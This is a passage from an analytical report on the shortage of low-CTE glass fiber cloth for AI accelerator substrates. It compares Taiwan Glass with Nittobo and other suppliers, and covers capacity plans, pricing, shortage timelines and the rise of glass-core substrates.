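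The laminate makers are also unnamed. "Major Taiwanese laminate makers" would normally include companies such as Elite Material, Taiwan Union Technology and ITEQ, but that is an inference from their size. The approval was also probably for low-Dk cloth.

The lack of names is only weak evidence that the cloth has no important customers. Laminate makers seldom disclose whose glass they use, and a chip company may not want competitors to know that it has found a second source. But the press has reported Nittobo's dealings with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft in some detail. If one of those three companies had approved Taiwan Glass's cloth for a leading accelerator, Taiwan Glass would have good reason to tell investors, although a confidentiality agreement could prevent it.

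It is hard to guess which kind of substrate the cloth would be approved for first. A new supplier might prefer phone or memory packages, where a failure costs less, but they need very thin cloth, which is harder to weave. Accelerator substrates use thicker cloth in their cores, but their customers are much more cautious.

### Evidence of volume shipments

Taiwan Glass was clearly selling more valuable cloth by 2025. The handbook reports that fiber sales from its Taiwan operations fell 15.6% by weight, to 43,000 tonnes, but rose 55.3% by value, to NT$6.876 billion. The average price per tonne therefore rose by about 84%:

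$$\frac{1.553}{0.844} \approx 1.84$$

The same calculation for its operations in mainland China, where sales fell 9.1% by weight and rose 17.8% by value, gives a price increase of about 30%. If the price of ordinary cloth rose equally in both places, Taiwan's sales would have been about NT$4.8 billion without the shift to high-end cloth. The shift would then have added roughly the other NT$2 billion. This estimate could be too low, because the mainland plants may also have moved to better products.

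Most of that NT$2 billion probably came from low-Dk cloth. Taiwan Glass already had production lines for it, laminate makers had approved it by August 2025, and the company was aiming for a large share of the low-Dk market. Low-CTE cloth may have contributed some of the revenue, but the tonnage and revenue figures would be about the same if it hadn't.

The evidence is better for 2026. In June Wang reported that orders from laminate makers had left both Nittobo and Taiwan Glass short of capacity for high-end cloth, though the shortage could have been in low-Dk cloth alone. On 20 October SET News cited brokers who said that T-glass was contributing to Taiwan Glass's revenue. This is the most direct sign that the company sells low-CTE cloth commercially, since brokers would be unlikely to mention trial samples in a revenue forecast. The summary does not give the amount, which could be a few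 percent of high-end sales or a large part of them.

A SET News article of 8 November describes shipments of both low-Dk and low-CTE cloth as brisk. According to its headline, customers are already booking orders for 2028, but the brokers cited in the summary say only that talks about such orders have taken place. Those talks may concern either cloth. Even a firm order for the low-CTE cloth would not show that a chip company had approved it, because the laminate maker placing the order could use the cloth in several products.

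## How far Taiwan Glass can ease the shortage left by Nittobo

Taiwan Glass can probably ease the shortage only slightly, and its best chance to do so is before Nittobo's next plant starts shipping in July 2027. Nittobo has about 90% of the market and plans to reach 3.6 times its current capacity by the end of the decade. Taiwan Glass doesn't report its low-CTE output separately from low-Dk, so outsiders can only put rough limits on its contribution.

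### Nittobo's expansion

Nittobo's board approved an earlier expansion in December 2019, allocating about JPY5 billion for more T-glass and low-Dk furnaces and citing demand from 5G networks and cloud computing, according to the company's *スペシャルガラスの国内生産設備増強に関するお知らせ* (2019). The furnaces were to go into existing factories and start from autumn 2020, less than a year later. 小島 reports that 5G demand fell short of the company's hopes, but the investment paid off when AI orders arrived.

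Nittobo's current expansion began with a new cloth plant in Fukushima. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry put the cost at about JPY7.2 billion and offered a subsidy of up to JPY2.4 billion (*供給確保計画の概要*, 2025). The plant should begin supplying cloth in July 2027 and roughly triple capacity. A month after the ministry's offer, Nittobo announced a JPY15 billion investment (Wang and Strom, *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027*). The ministry's smaller figure is probably the part that qualified for the subsidy.

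By August 2026, the date for the tripling had slipped to the year ending March 2029, according to a Nikkei report relayed by TrendForce. The plant may just need time to reach full output, but a yarn shortage could also hold it back. In *What Does Nittobo Do?*, the investment blogger Sean (2026) identifies new yarn furnaces as the bottleneck.

Nittobo's budgets fit that explanation. The 2025 plan adds twice the existing capacity for JPY15 billion, or JPY7.5 billion for each addition equal to the existing capacity. In November 2026 Nittobo announced another JPY20 billion, which Li reports will raise capacity from 3 to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029. That is about JPY33 billion for the same amount of added capacity, more than four times as much. The most likely reason is that the 2025 sum paid mainly for weaving, while other budgets paid for the furnaces. Nittobo has committed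 JPY80 billion to semiconductor materials in Japan and Taiwan, and it aims to double its Taiwanese capacity from the 2025 level by March 2028.

Nittobo's fiscal 2025 ended in March 2026, so fiscal 2029 runs to March 2030. (Some reports number the years differently and call the year to March 2027 "FY2027", which Nittobo calls fiscal 2026.) Growth to 3.6 times over four years averages 38% a year:

$$3.6^{1/4} \approx 1.38$$

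Supply will grow unevenly. Tripling it by fiscal 2028 requires growth of 44% a year, while the final step to 3.6 times is an increase of only 20%. If little new cloth arrives before the Fukushima plant opens, most of the increase will come between mid-2027 and early 2029.

### Putting Taiwan Glass on the same scale

To compare Taiwan Glass's contribution with these multiples, an outsider would need to calculate

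$$\text{contribution} = \frac{A \times y \times q}{N}$$

where A is the area of low-CTE cloth Taiwan Glass weaves in a year, y the share that passes inspection, q the share of good cloth that customers have approved for chip substrates, and N Nittobo's fiscal 2025 output. Taiwan Glass would have to disclose the first three, ideally for thick and thin cloth separately. Nittobo would have to help too, because its announcements give multiples of N and not N itself.

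Market shares give a rough estimate of how much Taiwan Glass could add. If Nittobo's fiscal 2025 output is 100 units and its share is 90%, all other producers together make about 11. Even if Taiwan Glass made all 11 and tripled its low-CTE output, in line with its plan to go from four high-grade lines to twelve, it would add 22 units, while Nittobo plans to add 260 by fiscal 2029.

Before July 2027, though, the same 22 would raise total supply by a fifth, from 111 to 133. That would help substrate makers, provided their customers had approved the cloth. Taiwan Glass could exceed 22 by moving furnaces from low-Dk to low-CTE glass, but the true number is probably well below that.

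Spending is a poor substitute for output figures here because Taiwan Glass's money covers fiber cloth in general, while Nittobo's is for T-glass. Taiwan Glass approved NT$9 billion in November, which is more than twice Nittobo's extra JPY20 billion at the exchange rates in the press reports.

### Prices and the next generation of glass

In August 2026 Nittobo said it had largely completed its T-glass price increases and planned no further ones, although high energy costs might change that. TrendForce relayed a Chinese report from May that Nittobo was keeping prices stable to support its expansion and strengthen its market position.

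By contrast, 中财网's newer report *日东纺AI电子布量利双升 T布涨价在即* (10 November 2026) relayed an analyst note predicting that Nittobo would raise T-glass prices as new capacity came into use, to improve its margins as well as cover costs. The article puts the profit margin of Nittobo's electronic materials business at 50%, well above the 36% implied by the company's August full-year targets, so its figures need some caution.

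If Nittobo holds its prices, Taiwan Glass will find it hard to charge more, except to buyers who can't get T-glass at all. If Nittobo raises them, a new supplier can earn more per square metre while its yields are still poor. Even at 36%, Nittobo could still cut prices substantially later, when rivals have paid for their furnaces and need to fill them.

Nittobo also plans to sell a glass with a CTE of 2.0 ppm/K, down from 2.8, as early as 2028. It is refining the new cloth using laminate makers' evaluations of samples, according to TrendForce. Qualification can easily take a year, so if a rival's 2.8 ppm/K cloth wins approval in 2027, designers of the largest packages could already be testing Nittobo's new cloth.

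The older grade will still have buyers, because approved products will keep using it and the new glass lowers a laminate's expansion only modestly. The change could even help Taiwan Glass, because each furnace Nittobo switches to the new glass stops making the older grade.

### Why the market shares conflict

The published shares look contradictory because they measure different markets:

| Company | Share | Market |
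| --- | --- | --- |
| Nittobo | About 90% | Low-CTE cloth for chip substrates |
| Nittobo | 60–70% | Second-generation low-Dk cloth |
| Nittobo | More than half | High-end cloth, apparently low-CTE and low-Dk together |
| Taiwan Glass | 18–20% | All glass fiber cloth, including ordinary E-glass |

The first figure is often given as a share of "the T-glass market". "T-glass" here has to mean low-CTE cloth in general, because the figure would make little sense if the term covered only Nittobo's product. The last two figures come from Taiwan Glass's chairman.

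Nittobo's shares can all be right at once. Suppose low-CTE cloth is a fifth of the high-end market. Nittobo's 90% of that fifth gives it 18% of the whole, so it needs only 40% of the remaining low-Dk market to reach half:

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

A low-Dk share of 40% is plausible if Nittobo is weaker in the first generation than in the second.

Taiwan Glass's 18–20% share is evidence that it can weave cloth on a large scale, but not that it could supply a fifth of the cloth needed for chip substrates. If Nittobo has 90% of the market for low-CTE cloth, Taiwan Glass and all the other suppliers share the remaining 10%.

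### The other suppliers

Taiwan Glass is one of several companies trying to enter the market for low-CTE glass cloth. In August 2026, DIGITIMES listed it with Nan Ya Plastics and Fulltech in a second supply chain that was gradually forming, but counted new capacity only after yields rise and customers approve the cloth. The companies are at very different stages of meeting those two conditions.

The Japanese company Unitika already supplies ultrathin low-CTE cloth for smartphone chip substrates, according to the Nikkei report relayed by TrendForce. That could ease the shortage for makers of BT substrates, but it does little for accelerators.

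Nan Ya and Baotek (建榮) work with Nittobo, so they add to its supply more than they compete with it. Nan Ya is to weave 20% of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027, TrendForce reported. The announcement doesn't specify how much of that will be T-glass and how much low-Dk, but the yarn promised to Nan Ya is low-Dk. Even if Nan Ya weaves only low-Dk cloth, that could free looms at Nittobo for T-glass. Baotek's prospects depend on how many of Nittobo's special products, including T-glass, it makes in late 2026 and 2027, according to 理財周刊. Neither arrangement protects buyers from a fire or furnace failure at Nittobo, and extra looms add little if yarn is the bottleneck.

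Fulltech makes its own glass. 理財周刊 reports that overseas customers had approved its low-CTE yarn by September 2026 but were still testing its cloth. If another weaver buys the yarn, it could be useful sooner than Fulltech's cloth, although laminate makers would probably have to test the other weaver's cloth too. A new Thai plant, intended partly for chip substrates, should start production gradually in the second half of 2027.

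But Fulltech has other uses for its capacity. It plans to convert some E-glass production in mainland China to low-Dk from 2027. It has also started certification of cloth made from quartz, an almost pure form of silica, according to *Fulltech sees low DK2 shipments rising, starts M9 quartz cloth certification* (Wang, 2026).

Asahi Kasei, already one of the two leading suppliers of low-Dk cloth, announced its entry into cloth for AI chip substrates in April 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged fiberglass cloth*. It has the customers and weaving experience to move quickly, but the announcement is little indication of when its cloth will be approved. Nippon Electric Glass is further behind and reportedly due to start production in 2027. If its cloth goes through the usual sequence of tests, it is unlikely to reach accelerators in volume before 2028.

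Taiwan Glass probably ranks near Fulltech in this group. It claims its cloth has been approved, while Fulltech's is still in testing, but neither company has named a customer or shown that its cloth is used in an AI chip package.

### How long the shortage could last

In June 2026 Wang reported that the shortages of low-CTE and Low-Dk2 cloth were expected to last through 2027. In August Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, suggested an even longer shortage, saying of the plan to triple capacity by March 2029 that "even this expansion will not be enough". Nittobo committed another JPY20 billion three months later, which makes his statement more credible, though a producer has reasons to talk up demand.

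The outcome depends on whether demand grows faster than supply. Suppose demand was 20% above supply in fiscal 2025, and supply from all producers grows at Nittobo's 38% a year. The time needed to close the gap is

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{demand}/\text{supply})}{\ln(1.38/\text{yearly growth in demand})}$$

The last column of the table adds 10% to total supply immediately, as would happen if the producers other than Nittobo, which have about a tenth of the market, doubled their output.

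| Growth in demand per year | Years to close the gap | Years with 10% more supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 40% | Never | Never |

The starting gap and the growth rates are hypothetical, and Nittobo's real growth will come later than on the smooth curve. Still, the table shows that a small supplier can matter, since 10% more cloth halves the wait in the middle case. The extra cloth can't end the shortage if demand keeps growing faster than supply.

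Some of today's demand may come from over-ordering, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more than they need. By January 2026 laminate makers were banning changes to orders, according to DIGITIMES. If customers have been over-ordering, demand could drop quickly once deliveries improve. A cut in AI spending would have a similar effect, and Nittobo's experience with 5G shows that forecasts of demand for this glass can be badly wrong.

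Shortages of other materials could also hide the shortage of cloth. Wang expected a type of very smooth copper foil to become the next constraint (*Nvidia takes PCB material competition upstream as HVLP4 copper foil gap widens*, June 2026). If a lack of foil delays server boards, chip companies may need fewer substrates, and so less cloth, until the foil arrives.

Ibiden, a Japanese substrate maker, will spend JPY171.5 billion on a plant for GPU substrates that opens in the fiscal year starting April 2030, according to Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026). The investment suggests continued demand for large substrates, but their cores may not contain glass cloth.

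### Substrates with a solid glass core

A glass-core substrate replaces the cloth-and-resin core with a solid sheet of glass. Manufacturers make tiny holes through the sheet and fill or line them with copper to carry signals and power, a technique called through-glass via (TGV). They then add the wiring layers as on an ordinary core. The glass is stiffer than laminate, and manufacturers can choose its CTE to suit the package, but it is brittle, and cracks around the holes and edges are a serious problem. Most of the cloth in an ABF substrate is in the core, so a switch to solid glass would remove most of the need for cloth.

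*Glass substrates, TGV set to reshape 2027 advanced packaging race* (Han, 2026) reports that glass substrate suppliers are aiming for 2027 and 2028. But *TSMC glass substrate rollout unlikely before 2030* (Chang, 2026) argues that production is advancing more slowly than headlines suggest. TSMC's timing matters especially for glass cloth because its CoWoS packages account for so much of the demand.

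Separating validation from volume production makes the two timetables easier to reconcile. The Taiwanese company TPK has finished a pilot line and aims to validate its core technology by the end of 2027 and begin mass production in 2028, according to Han's *TPK targets 2028 TGV mass production with NT$6 billion investment* (2026). Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) will spend JPY43 billion on a line that should start up in 2028 and reach mass production later than TPK, in fiscal 2030, according to IT之家's *DNP斥资430亿日元建设TGV玻璃芯基板量产线，目标2030财年量产* (2026). Substrate makers are already testing DNP's samples.

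Chip and substrate companies are taking glass cores seriously. Samsung Electro-Mechanics signed a joint-venture agreement with a Sumitomo Chemical subsidiary in July to make them (Wang, 2026, *Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Sumitomo Chemical to form glass-core venture for chip substrates*). Nvidia is reportedly paying the Korean company JNTC for samples, including cores 2 mm thick (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly buys glass substrate samples from Korea's JNTC*). Paying for samples shows more interest than accepting free ones, but it is still far from approving a product.

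Glass cores are therefore unlikely to end the shortage before 2028 and could start to reduce demand for cloth around 2030, just as Nittobo finishes its expansion. Taiwan Glass could partly protect itself by switching furnaces from low-CTE to low-Dk glass, which is used in circuit boards that glass-core substrates don't replace. That would help only if low-Dk cloth still sold at a good price, and other glassmakers might be making the same switch.
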